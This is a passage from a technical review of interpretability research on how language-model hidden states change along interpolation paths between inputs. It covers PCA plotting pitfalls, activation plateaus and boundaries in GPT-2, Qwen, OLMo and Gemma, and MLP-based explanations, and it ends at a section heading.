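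A two-dimensional plot cannot show four plateaus faithfully if the jumps between them are all perpendicular. Three such jumps of length 1 would appear with lengths of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.87.

The same shortening can create plateaus that do not exist. On a path of 50 states separated by perpendicular steps of length 1, the $j$-th step appears in the plot with length

$$0.2\,\sqrt{\sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{\pi j}{50}\right) + \sin^2\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi j}{50}\right)}.$$

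This is 0.03 for the first and last steps and reaches 0.25 further in. The points are therefore close together at the ends of the arc and up to nine times farther apart between them, although the state moves at a constant rate. The spacing was reliable on the toy paths only because those paths are two-dimensional.

### Checking a plot

The plot should show every point and mark its α, for instance by colour, because a line alone hides the spacing between points and unlabelled clusters are easy to misread. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies models that reason in hidden vectors instead of written words, and colours each point by its reasoning step. The points for one model, COCONUT, formed two lobes joined by a bridge. The colours showed that one lobe held early steps and the other held late steps. Without the colours, a reader might have thought the lobes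 separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but the average paths for the two lay on top of each other.

The spacing of the grid also needs checking, because PCA gives every point the same weight. If an experimenter adds 50 extra values of α around a suspected boundary, the axes shift to fit the hidden states there. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* reports fairly different curves for the same training runs depending on whether points were sampled at even or logarithmic intervals. Fitting the axes to an evenly spaced grid and then projecting the extra points onto them avoids this shift.

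The experimenter can test whether an arc is more than generic by comparing it with arcs from paths with shuffled steps. To make such a path, the experimenter computes the differences $h_i - h_{i-1}$, puts them in random order and adds them up again from $h_0$. The shuffled path has the same start, end and step lengths as the real one. If its arc looks much the same, the real arc is not evidence of an organised route. Shuffling the hidden states themselves would not work, because PCA ignores their order. A simulation in *Universal prediction of cell-cycle position using transfer learning* confirms that data with permuted times have equivalent principal components.

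*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a paper on compressing tokens, uses a stricter version that also gives each step a random direction. It counts the components needed to explain 99% of a trajectory's variance. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the real trajectories needed 0.82 to 0.89 times as many components as the random ones, so most of their apparent simplicity also appears in random walks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the real trajectories needed more components than the random ones. On an input path, random directions also remove the steady movement from one input to the other, so a real path may need fewer components just because it has that movement. Shuffling the original steps is a fairer comparison because it preserves the overall movement.

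Neither comparison can detect a jump, because both keep the step lengths, and reordering the steps doesn't remove a spike in their lengths. A walk with equal step lengths is more useful for detecting jumps, since it shows how much the projection alone crowds points together.

*High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017), a study of influenza virus evolution, recommends another test, which is to split the data in two and fit the axes to one part only. On an input path, one could fit them to the first half and measure how much of the variance in the second half they explain. For a high-dimensional random walk, they explain almost none of it, because the later steps are perpendicular to everything before them. A trajectory that stays in a plane would pass, provided the first half bends enough to determine that plane.

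The caption should state the share of the variance that the plot leaves out. The share that the plot does show equals the average squared distance between plotted points divided by the average squared distance between the full states. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, the first two components explain 8.7% and 7.4% of the variance, so the plot omits 84% of it, and a typical distance in the plot is only about 40% of the true one.

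The last check is to measure each visible gap in the full space. Projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it, so two states are at least as far apart as they appear in the plot. But the other steps may be just as long and look shorter because they point out of the plane. A gap is evidence of a jump only if its full-space distance is also much larger than that of the other steps on the path. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA plots for display and computes all its measures in the full space.

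In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had BERT replace one randomly chosen token of a text at a time, for 10,000 steps, and plotted vectors for the resulting sentences. They interpreted tight clusters in the plots as traps, meaning texts that hardly changed for hundreds or thousands of steps. They noted that more traps could exist in the 766 dimensions the plots left out, and used cosine distances between the full vectors to search for traps. Across 30 runs they found 17 traps, one of which lasted 4,950 steps.

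A turning point in the plot needs separate evidence before it can be treated as meaningful. *Dynamics of Transient Structure* treats the second component's reversal partway through training as meaningful only because it happens when a separate measure, the model's error on unfamiliar tasks, is lowest. On an input path, the random-walk parabola turns at α = 0.5, so a turn near the midpoint is expected even if nothing special happens there. A turn at α = 0.3 would be more interesting, especially if the model's top next-word prediction changed at the same point.

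## Do hidden states change smoothly or in jumps between two inputs?

Experiments have found both smooth changes and jumps. When two texts call for different next words, a hidden state in a late layer usually stays close to its starting value, makes most of its change within a short stretch of the path between the inputs, and then stays close to its final value. When the texts are similar, it tends to change at a nearly even rate. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two best-known papers, by Janiak and colleagues and by Marro and colleagues, comes from what they measured and how they plotted it.

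### Small pushes in GPT-2

This line of work began with experiments that changed the hidden state for a single text. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 small on ten-token extracts from web pages and changed the last token's hidden state after the first layer. They measured the effect on the next-word probabilities with KL divergence, which is 0 for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ more. In one version, they turned the state towards random targets while keeping its length constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when the state had moved about two thirds of its own length.

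For comparison, they started from artificial states, drawn at random from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones. The KL divergence rose as soon as they moved away from these states. Typical random points in the same region therefore lack the delay before the rise that real states show.

Lawrence Chan, a commenter on the report, thought this unsurprising. He argued that similar texts produce slightly different hidden states and mostly need the same prediction, so any model that predicts well should tolerate small changes around real states. Heimersheim replied that this is a reason to expect plateaus but doesn't explain how the layers produce them. He had also tried pushing the hidden state at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between real and random disappeared, which suggests the difference depends on the layers in between.

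In a second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel always started from a real state and varied only the target. Pushes towards another text's state changed the output sooner than pushes towards a random target. This seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions made of real features. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. Moving a state $a$ towards a target $t$ gives

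$$a + \alpha(t-a) = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,t,$$

so the push removes part of the original state as well as adding part of the target. Lee and Heimersheim instead pushed along the difference between two other states, neither of them the original. They ran this on about 2 million tokens, with the pushes at layer 6. Directions that subtracted the original state changed the output more on average, whether the target was real or random. Once they left that subtraction out, real and random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim has since added a note to the first report to say that he is less confident in its result on directions.

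Many of the new curves also began with a plateau, but the correction still matters for interpolation because every path from one text to another fades out the first state while bringing in the second. A jump halfway along could therefore come from losing A, gaining B, or both. An experimenter could separate the two effects by scaling $a$ down without adding $b$, and then adding $b$ without scaling $a$ down.

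### A plateau that comes from the measure

KL divergence can produce a flat start by itself. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved the hidden state in a straight line just before the model turns it into probabilities. The KL curve still looked like a step, even though no layers remained to create a plateau.

A model that chooses between two words shows why. The gap between its raw scores for the words, called logits, determines their probabilities. Suppose the gap falls evenly from 5 to −5, so that the first word's probability drops from 99.3% to 0.7%. The KL divergence from the starting probabilities reaches only 1% of its final value a quarter of the way along the path, and 13% at the midpoint. The KL curve therefore appears to start with a plateau, although the logits change at a constant rate.

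For this reason Giglemiani and colleagues mainly used the L2 distance in the last layer. They pushed 1,000 states of GPT-2 small towards the states of other texts. Before the jump, the L2 curve was a straight slope, not a flat line, so a plateau in GPT-2 small is a stretch of slow, steady movement when measured by L2 distance. On paths that ended exactly at the other text's state, the curve left its initial slope about 30% of the way along on average, and the steepest step came at 52%. Nearly all the jumps fell between 30% and 70%.

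With random targets, the steepest step came later, on average 65% of the way along the path. These paths also gradually remove the original state, so Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies to that comparison too.

Giglemiani and colleagues also studied what produces a plateau around a state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a small number of active features, and built artificial states from such features. In the best version, they replaced the original state's strongest feature with one that occurs about as often, and chose the other features so that their angles to the strongest one stayed about the same. They then measured how far they could push each state before the last layer's activations changed by more than a set amount. Even the best artificial states had weaker plateaus than real states, and looked much like random states in this test. Combining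 plausible features is apparently not enough to reproduce a real state's plateau, at least with the features this autoencoder found.

### From one text to another

Janiak and colleagues followed whole paths between two texts by patching in mixtures after the first layer, as in the five-step procedure above, and plotting the relative distance in the last layer. For the pair ending in "was very" and "was in", the curve for Qwen2-0.5B stayed low, rose sharply and levelled off. For a similar pair, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

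Janiak and colleagues chose three similar and three dissimilar pairs by hand. The similar pairs include "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in", and the dissimilar pairs include "to call her" and "to call him". By ordinary standards, "her" and "him" are at least as similar as "of" and "in". But Qwen2-0.5B's top prediction is "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", so differences in what should come next may matter more than differences in meaning. The two kinds of pair behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that more capable models make precise predictions even for very similar texts.

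The main experiment used the 1,000 pairs of unrelated book extracts. It tested the open model family OLMo at 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2 at 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. In both families, larger models had a steeper median curve and a higher median of the paths' maximum slopes. Size is partly confounded with depth, since OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B has 16. Comparing Qwen2-1.5B with Qwen2-7B is fairer because both have 28 layers.

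The curves also became steeper as training went on, and this levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The curves of untrained models were close to straight, so the architecture alone doesn't produce plateaus. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper with more compute* (2024), a workshop version, describes its experiments as preliminary in the abstract.

A steeper median curve could mean that the boundaries got sharper, or that more pairs of texts had a boundary between them. Janiak and colleagues examined the boundaries directly by taking a flat slice through the space of hidden states in OLMo-7B, spanned by the states of three texts. They coloured each point by how close its output was to the output of each text. In the untrained model, the colours blended gradually. With training, the slice divided into patches of solid colour with increasingly thin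 borders, and in a few slices a patch seemed to split in two. Training may therefore both sharpen existing boundaries and create new ones, but a handful of slices isn't enough to tell how much each effect contributes to the steeper curve.

Janiak and colleagues gauged the size of these patches by comparing the MLP gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B at the two ends of each path. A gate is a number that controls how much a unit contributes to the MLP's output, and when it changes sign, the unit roughly switches on or off. Hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates had changed sign, although the model's output had usually crossed only one boundary.

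In simpler networks, whose units switch fully on or off, each combination of on and off units defines a polytope, a region in which the network is exactly linear. Earlier researchers used the number of polytopes to describe how complex a network is. By that standard, one plateau covers many polytopes. The count is a weak lower bound, because it ignores the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back. It also doesn't show where on the path the gates switched, so many of them could have switched near the boundary.

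Janiak and colleagues then sorted the pairs by maximum slope, where 1 means a perfectly even change. Pairs below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, even when the texts had nothing else in common. In one such pair, two unrelated biblical passages both end with "they". Pairs above 10 had different last tokens. The researchers interpreted this as support for a link between plateaus and meaning.

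There are two reasons to doubt that reading. One layer into the model, two states for the same token still contain the same embedding, so they are probably close together, and a short path is less likely to cross a boundary. Also, in about two thirds of the printed examples with steep slopes, one text ends in a line break and the other in a word or punctuation mark, so some of the steepest jumps may come from a difference in layout. A better test would compare pairs whose starting vectors are equally far apart and whose last tokens are all ordinary words.

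### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues mixed the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", before any layer, and asked Llama 3 about the mixture. As the mixture moved from "apples" to "bananas", the model's answer to whether it is red changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". Its answer to whether the mixture is a fruit stayed "yes" throughout. Its answer for the mixture's most common colour went from "red" to "green" to "yellow". Gemma 1 and Mistral did the same, and Gemma 2 did so partly.

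Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler possible explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. Suppose a model gives apples a 70% chance of being red, 28% green and 2% yellow, and gives bananas the same figures with red and yellow swapped. If the logits move in a straight line from one set to the other, then at the midpoint green has 54%, and red and yellow have 23% each. Green becomes the most likely color because it is the second most likely for both fruits. This could happen without the model representing an intermediate fruit.

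Marro and colleagues also ran a broader test with 50 pairs of objects and four yes/no questions about each pair. They took 40 steps along each path and calculated $M$, the steepest slope of the answer's probability divided by the probability's total range. As before, if the probability changed at its steepest rate throughout, the whole change would take up $1/M$ of the path. They could use only pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens, so the number of usable pairs varied by model.

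| Model | Usable object pairs | Average $M$ | $1/M$ | Questions with a probability outside the range of the endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 4.96 | 20% | 32% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 42 | 5.09 | 20% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 5.40 | 19% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 7.45 | 13% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 17 | 9.01 | 11% | 24% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 17 | 9.28 | 11% | 15% |

In Marro and colleagues' results, Phi 3 has the highest average and Gemma 2 is below the overall average of 6.21, although they write that Llama 2 and Gemma 2 have higher values than the rest. More importantly, the three models with the steepest averages also have the fewest usable pairs. Phi 3 and Llama 2 had 17 pairs each, compared with 42 for the Gemma models. The apparent differences between models could therefore come from differences in the questions. Recomputing the averages on pairs that all six models can use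 would show whether they do.

The last column counts questions for which the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 above both of its endpoint values or at least 0.05 below both. About a fifth of the questions overall did this. On those paths, the answer changes neither steadily nor in a single jump. $M$ can't separate these paths from ones where the change is steep but direct.

$M$ also depends on the conversion of logits into probabilities. Suppose again that the answer is either "yes" or "no", and that the gap between their logits changes evenly from 5 to −5. The conversion alone then gives an $M$ of 2.5. For $M$ to reach 6.2 this way, the gap would have to change by about 25, which is a lot for one swapped word.

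The problem is worse when both ends have the same answer, as they should for half of the questions. If the gap in favour of "yes" rises evenly from 5 to 15, the probability of "yes" rises from 99.3% to almost 100%. Nearly all of that change comes at the beginning, so $M$ is 8.8 on a 40-step grid. A model that moved at a constant rate and never came close to changing its answer would appear steeper than the average model in the table. The published averages are therefore weak evidence about how sharply hidden states change.

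### How far do the two pictures conflict?

The papers' findings are compatible, because a model can give sensible outputs for mixtures even if its output changes mostly in a small part of the path. Marro and colleagues reject the idea that a model trained on separate words can handle only separate words, which would mean that a mixture should produce nonsense or one of the two original answers. Janiak and colleagues reject the idea that the output changes at the same rate everywhere along the path.

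An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, makes the overlap concrete. Let

$$f(\alpha)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\alpha-1/2)}}.$$

A logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1 with rate $k$ has a steepest slope of $k/4$ and goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over a stretch of length $4.39/k$. With a steepest slope of 6.2, the average in Marro and colleagues' experiment, $k$ is 24.8 and the stretch covers 18% of the path. On a grid of 40 steps, that is about seven steps, none of which changes the output by more than 16% of its range. A plot would show the output passing continuously through intermediate values, but unevenly, with four fifths of the change in less than a fifth of the path. With a steepest slope of 10, the threshold above which Janiak and colleagues listed their steepest pairs, the same stretch would cover 11% of the path.

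The choice of texts also adds to the difference between the results. "Apples" and "bananas" are both plural nouns for fruit and can take the same place in most sentences, so they are more like the pair "mist" and "dust" than the pair "very" and "in". Janiak and colleagues' results therefore suggest a fairly gradual change between them. The unrelated book extracts usually end in tokens with different roles, which makes jumps more likely.

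The experiments also differ in the positions they use. Janiak and colleagues mixed and recorded states at the last position. In Marro and colleagues' questions, such as "Are apples red?", the mixed word comes earlier, so the answer at the end depends on what attention carries forward. Marro and colleagues mixed inputs before the first layer, so their mixed states pass through at least as many layers as Janiak and colleagues' do. Since sharpness tends to grow with the number of layers after the mixing point, the choice of layer can't by itself explain why Marro and colleagues' curves look smoother.

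Rescaling creates another false contrast, because relative distance always ends at 1, however little the hidden state has moved. Suppose the drift for two similar texts rises evenly from 0 to 2. For two dissimilar texts, it rises from 0 to 2 over the first 40% of the path, to 98 over the next 20%, and to 100 over the last 40%. After rescaling, the similar pair gives a straight line and the dissimilar pair gives two plateaus with a jump between them. But before rescaling, the dissimilar pair's drift rises faster even on its plateaus, at 5 per unit of α, than the similar pair's drift, which rises at 2 per unit of α.

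Almost any smooth function looks straight over a short enough path. If an experimenter took only the first third of a path with a jump and rescaled it, the slow, straight slope that Giglemiani and colleagues found would also become a diagonal line. We would therefore expect a straight curve for "mist" and "dust" if both lie on the same plateau, which is how Janiak and colleagues interpret it. The curve does not show that the model responds differently to similar texts than to dissimilar ones. Plotting the drift in its original units beside the rescaled curve would make this visible.

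Averaging can also hide jumps. In Giglemiani and colleagues' experiment, the position of the steepest step had a standard deviation of 7.4% of the path. If every curve jumped instantaneously, at positions normally distributed with that spread, their mean would be a smooth S-shaped curve with a steepest slope of only 5.4. Lee and Heimersheim reported mean curves, so the gentle rise after their plateaus doesn't rule out abrupt jumps in single cases. Janiak and colleagues' median curves are less affected. If every curve is the same step at a different position, taking the median at each value of α still gives a step.

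The detours are all that remains of the conflict. A boundary between two plateaus leaves no obvious place for a third answer such as "green", and for a fifth of Marro and colleagues' questions, probabilities went outside the range of the endpoints. Neither experiment tested whether the hidden states on those paths settle near a third state or just pass through quickly. Recording both the hidden states and the answers on the same paths would show which happens.

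### Newer models and the case of Gemma

In later experiments on GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025, *Activation Plateaus*) again found two plateaus with a sharp boundary between them for one pair of prompts, but a nearly straight curve for another pair. They mixed the states along an arc and measured distance from both ends, so the difference between the pairs does not depend on linear mixing or on measuring from only one end.

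Finlayson and colleagues tested three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They traced circular paths through the hidden states of two unrelated texts and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. This measurement is a Lipschitz profile with the angle as the input. The speed was low near each real state and rose between them to a peak they call a velocity barrier. In Llama, the barrier appeared over a block of only about four layers. A dip in the inputs' norm can't have caused it, because the norm was constant along the path.

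The control used pairs of artificial states, either drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real states or made by shuffling each coordinate among real states. These also lay in low-speed regions, but the two states in a pair generally shared one region, with no barrier between them. In a test on 128 fresh pairs of real states, a randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair 94% to more than 99% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of artificial state. This is stronger evidence than the earlier curves because it shows that passing through several layers doesn't create a barrier between just any two points.

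The barriers also coincide with changes in the output. When Finlayson and colleagues moved Llama's states from English towards Chinese, the states in one low-speed region led to English tokens and those in the next led to Chinese tokens. They expect the pattern to be more complicated for very similar states, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts. Janiak and colleagues found nearly even change in those cases.

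Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, Google's family of open models, which is the one reported exception. They did not say which version of Gemma they used or what its curves looked like. Two years later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. When they turned early states towards wealth or gender, the state near the end of the model hardly moved at small angles and moved much more at larger ones, based on the median over 30 five-token prompts.

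Both reports could be correct. The 2024 experiment moved states in a straight line from one text to another and recorded the last layer. The 2026 experiment pushed states towards concepts while keeping their length constant, and did not record the last layer. Gemma could have a plateau around each text and still show an unusual curve between two texts, or the exception could come from its last layer. In Marro and colleagues' measurements of answers, neither Gemma 1 nor Gemma 2 stands out from Llama 3. Repeating the 2024 procedure on a named version of Gemma, and recording states at both of the last two layers, would show whether the exception is real.

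The largest model in these experiments, Phi 3 Medium, has 14 billion parameters, and the comparisons across sizes stop at 7 billion. Nobody has yet shown whether the boundaries keep getting sharper in models much larger than these.

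## Where in the network do plateaus and jumps arise?

In GPT-2 Large, plateaus and boundaries build up gradually over many layers, and they come from the MLPs rather than attention. Shinkle and Heimersheim showed this in 2025 by changing one part of the experiment or model at a time. It is less clear why the MLPs have this effect.

In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, Shinkle and Heimersheim studied the two kinds of pair mentioned earlier, one that produces plateaus and one that gives a nearly straight curve. The texts in a pair differ only in the last token, as in "The house was big" and "The house was in". The results explain how plateaus form in only a few examples from one model.

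### How depth affects the curve

In the first experiment, the mixtures were patched in at one early layer and the hidden state was recorded after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little sharper. So no single layer creates the boundary, and neither does the final conversion into word probabilities. But a later recording point is both deeper in the model and further from the patch, so this experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

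Next they varied the layer they patched and always recorded the last layer. Earlier patches gave sharper boundaries, which suggests that sharpness depends on the number of layers between the patch and the recording point. To check, they kept that number constant and moved both points together. Plateaus appeared even late in the model, although early layers sharpened their boundaries more than late ones. The experiments don't explain that difference.

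Finlayson and colleagues' results in newer models are consistent with this. Over a single layer, the output appeared to change at much the same speed around real and artificial states. The barrier between pairs of real states became visible only over several layers.

### Attention, MLPs and normalisation

To separate the effects of attention and the MLPs, Shinkle and Heimersheim averaged each layer's attention output over the whole path and used that average at every α. The attention outputs then no longer depended on α, so only the MLPs could bend the path. This barely changed the curves. When they averaged the MLP outputs instead and let attention vary, the plateaus disappeared.

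This shows that the plateaus depend on MLP outputs that vary along the path, at least when the texts differ in the last token. In that setup, attention receives little varying input because the earlier positions are the same at every α. If the changed word comes earlier, as in "Are apples red?", its effect can reach the last position only through attention, so attention might contribute more to the shape of the curve.

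Attention could in principle produce plateaus, as the earlier three-token example showed. A patch at the last position could have the same effect. Suppose one attention head divides its weight between two earlier tokens, and the difference between their scores falls evenly from 10 to −10 along the path. The first token's weight stays above 0.96 for the first third of the path, then falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over 22% of the path. The head's output therefore has two plateaus with a boundary between them. The experiment didn't show this, possibly because GPT-2 Large adds the outputs of 20 heads in each layer. If the heads switch at different values of α, their sum changes gradually.

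Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to the MLPs, in models with a different type of MLP. In some experiments they removed all context except the start-of-text marker, so attention had almost no context to use. Real states still lay in a distinct region. A layer lengthened states there moderately, but lengthened those in surrounding directions much more.

LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each MLP, was another possible cause. Like RMSNorm, it magnifies changes to short vectors. Shinkle and Heimersheim mixed along an arc to keep the hidden state from becoming shorter at the patch, but in later layers it still became shorter near the boundary. They therefore repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed LayerNorm by further training. The curves were almost the same, with slightly less sharp boundaries.

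A model can therefore have plateaus without LayerNorm. LayerNorm could still contribute to plateaus in ordinary models, though. This model was first trained with LayerNorm, and the MLPs may have taken over its role during the further training. A model trained without LayerNorm from the start would be a better test.

### Where the MLPs are sensitive

Shinkle and Heimersheim then measured the step distances in each layer and compared them with the Frobenius norm of each MLP's Jacobian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The step distances peaked at the boundary, and so did the norm, in layer after layer. Near the boundary, a small change in an MLP's input therefore has an unusually large effect on its output.

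The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian reflects sensitivity averaged over all directions rather than along the path. Shinkle and Heimersheim note that applying the Jacobian to the step direction might be more informative.

Low MLP sensitivity can explain why a plateau looks flat compared with a boundary, but not why states on it would move closer together. An MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so if the output didn't respond to the input at all, differences between states would pass through unchanged. To shrink a difference, the MLP's output has to change with the input, in a direction that opposes the difference.

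They also counted how many MLP neurons switched on or off between neighbouring values of α, treating a neuron as on if its output was positive. They divided the count by the distance the MLP's input had moved, since a longer step would cross more switching points anyway. The density of switches still rose at the boundary in most layers, but not for the pair without plateaus.

Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates change sign on a path that usually crosses only one boundary. The newer count suggests that these switches cluster at the boundary, at least in GPT-2 Large, but it doesn't prove that they cause the boundary. GPT-2's neurons respond smoothly, so a neuron's output is close to zero just before and just after it switches. Freezing only the neurons that switch near the boundary would show how much they contribute.

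### How small effects compound

A sharp boundary doesn't require any sharp layer. Suppose each layer stretches differences by a factor of 1.3 at the boundary and shrinks them to 0.8 of their size on a plateau. After ten layers, the factors are

$$1.3^{10} \approx 13.8, \qquad 0.8^{10} \approx 0.11 .$$

Two steps that were equally long at the patch now differ in length by a factor of about 128. If the layers left differences on the plateau unchanged instead of shrinking them, the factor would still be 13.8. A plot of relative distance would show plateaus in both cases.

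The Jacobian spike in GPT-2 Large also gets narrower with depth. Shinkle and Heimersheim attribute this to each layer moving the mixtures, which start out evenly spaced, away from the boundary and towards the two ends. By the later layers, few remain in the region where the MLPs are sensitive.

A one-dimensional toy model shows both effects. Let $x = \alpha - 0.5$, so that the boundary is at 0, and let every layer apply the same function:

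$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1.3\,x & \text{if } |x| \le 0.1, \\ 0.8\,x + 0.05 & \text{if } x > 0.1, \\ 0.8\,x - 0.05 & \text{if } x < -0.1. \end{cases}$$

| | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path in the sensitive region when it enters the layer | 20% | 7% | 1.9% |
| Steepest slope after the layer, relative to the total change | 1.4 | 5.6 | 24.9 |
| Share of the total change in the first quarter of the path | 22% | 12% | 5% |

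The sensitive region has the same width in every layer, but fewer mixtures fall within it each time. The rest move towards −0.25 or 0.25, the two stable points of the function. Together, ten layers that each have a gentle effect turn an even path into two plateaus with a steep boundary between them.

Neighbouring layers in a real model may stretch different directions, as in the earlier example of two layers that cancel out. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) compares the most-stretched directions of neighbouring layers and finds that their alignment is close to chance, except for a peak in the middle layers of a trained OLMo model. Multiplying the layers' Jacobian norms would therefore overstate the total stretch.

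This doesn't refute the compounding argument, because a trajectory may not follow the directions that a layer stretches most. The actual stretch of each step is its length after the layer divided by its length before it, and these factors multiply exactly across layers. The argument holds if the factors are high at the same α in many layers, which an experimenter can check from the step distances alone.

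### Why would MLPs flatten differences?

One explanation is the error correction described earlier, in which the model suppresses interference between features in superposition. For example, in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network with 100 features learns to make every active output slightly too small, which reduces how much signal leaks into the outputs of inactive features. In a deep model, such leaks could accumulate from layer to layer unless something removed them.

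Neurons with thresholds could produce plateaus and jumps by blocking small activations and passing on large ones. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that a hidden state in GPT-2 small contains about 100 active features out of roughly 20,000. A random push of length 1 in its 768 dimensions typically changes the component along any one feature by 0.036, which might stay below the threshold. A push of the same length along a single feature changes the component along that feature by 1.

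Plateaus alone cannot confirm this explanation. Lawrence Chan objected that any model that predicts well should tolerate small changes, even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't show whether there is superposition, but he still thought that explaining them required some kind of error correction.

Another explanation is learned robustness. The model may have learned to treat similar states similarly, so that real states lie in broad basins whether or not features interfere. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when experimenters inject a vector into the residual stream, its effect fades over the following layers and the state turns back towards its original direction.

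Finlayson and colleagues saw a related effect with artificial states that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Many layers shortened these states, although layers usually lengthen real ones. To shorten a state, a layer's output must point partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in so many dimensions. After more layers, the artificial states began to grow at about the same rate as real ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model had moved them into a more natural region.

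Calling a plateau a "basin" may suggest more stability than the layers provide. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) searched two GPT-2 and two Pythia models for directions that the layers' combined effect would leave unchanged. Of 111 candidates, only 9 attracted nearby states from all sides, while 91 were saddles, which attract states along some directions and repel them along others. A plateau can still form without a permanent resting point, because the model only has to bring states together over a few dozen layers.

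A third possibility is that natural states lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that the layers return states that are off the surface to it. The directions that count as errors would then vary from one state to another because the surface curves. If the MLPs instead correct interference between linear features, the same feature directions should matter everywhere.

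Layers may also correct one another in an undisturbed model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2025) reports that layers partly correct the previous layer's output in five of seven major model families. It suggests this happens because one layer outputs several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. Some of the mechanisms that flatten differences may therefore be part of ordinary computation rather than protection against noise.

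### A test for feature-specific correction

The interference explanation also implies that a network that removes interference but keeps real features should respond sooner to a push along one feature than to an equally large push along a blend of features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction, and they tested for it in their June 2026 rotation experiment.

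The tests required directions that might be features, and most used contrastive directions. Each contrastive direction is the average difference between the hidden states of at least 30 matched prompt pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". *Finding features in transformers*, a report from March 2026, had already shown that models respond much more strongly to such directions than to random ones. This doesn't confirm the prediction, because a model could be more sensitive to some directions without treating features differently from their blends.

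The June experiment measured the difference in four steps.

1. Take the last token's hidden state after layer 2 for 30 five-token web extracts, called anchors.
2. Turn each state towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant. Patch it in, record how far the state at the second-to-last layer has moved, and take the median over the anchors.
3. Find the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest angle at which this median exceeds a threshold. For a pair of directions, the threshold is half of the smaller of their two maximum responses.
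4. Repeat this for blends of the two directions, after making them perpendicular, and fit a curve to the angles.

A blend has the direction $\cos\varphi\, d_1 + \sin\varphi\, d_2$. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions and $\beta(\varphi)$ is the angle for the blend, the curve is

$$\left(\frac{\sin\beta(\varphi)\cos\varphi}{\sin\beta_1}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{\sin\beta(\varphi)\sin\varphi}{\sin\beta_2}\right)^{p} = 1 .$$

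This curve is a superellipse. At $p = 2$ it is an ordinary ellipse, and blends of the two directions break the plateau as easily as either direction alone, after scaling each direction by its own sensitivity. As $p rises$, the curve bulges towards a rectangle, and blends need a larger push to break the plateau. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, the best fit was $p = 2.40$, and the measured points deviated from the curve by 1.2% on average.

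| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for large effects (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

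The differences between random texts are the strictest control. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built them like the contrastive directions, except that the paired texts had no concept in common. The exponent for these differences was near 2, which suggests that the higher values come from the concepts rather than from subtracting and averaging hidden states.

The contrastive result came from 318 pairs of directions, covering 14 concepts such as age and honesty, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Rotating 40 of these pairs towards random directions steadily lowered the exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0. For contrastive directions, the exponent stayed above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B.

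They also varied the layers, the token position, the threshold, the source of the anchors and the measure of change. Across all these checks, including the other models, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

### Why an exponent above 2 matters

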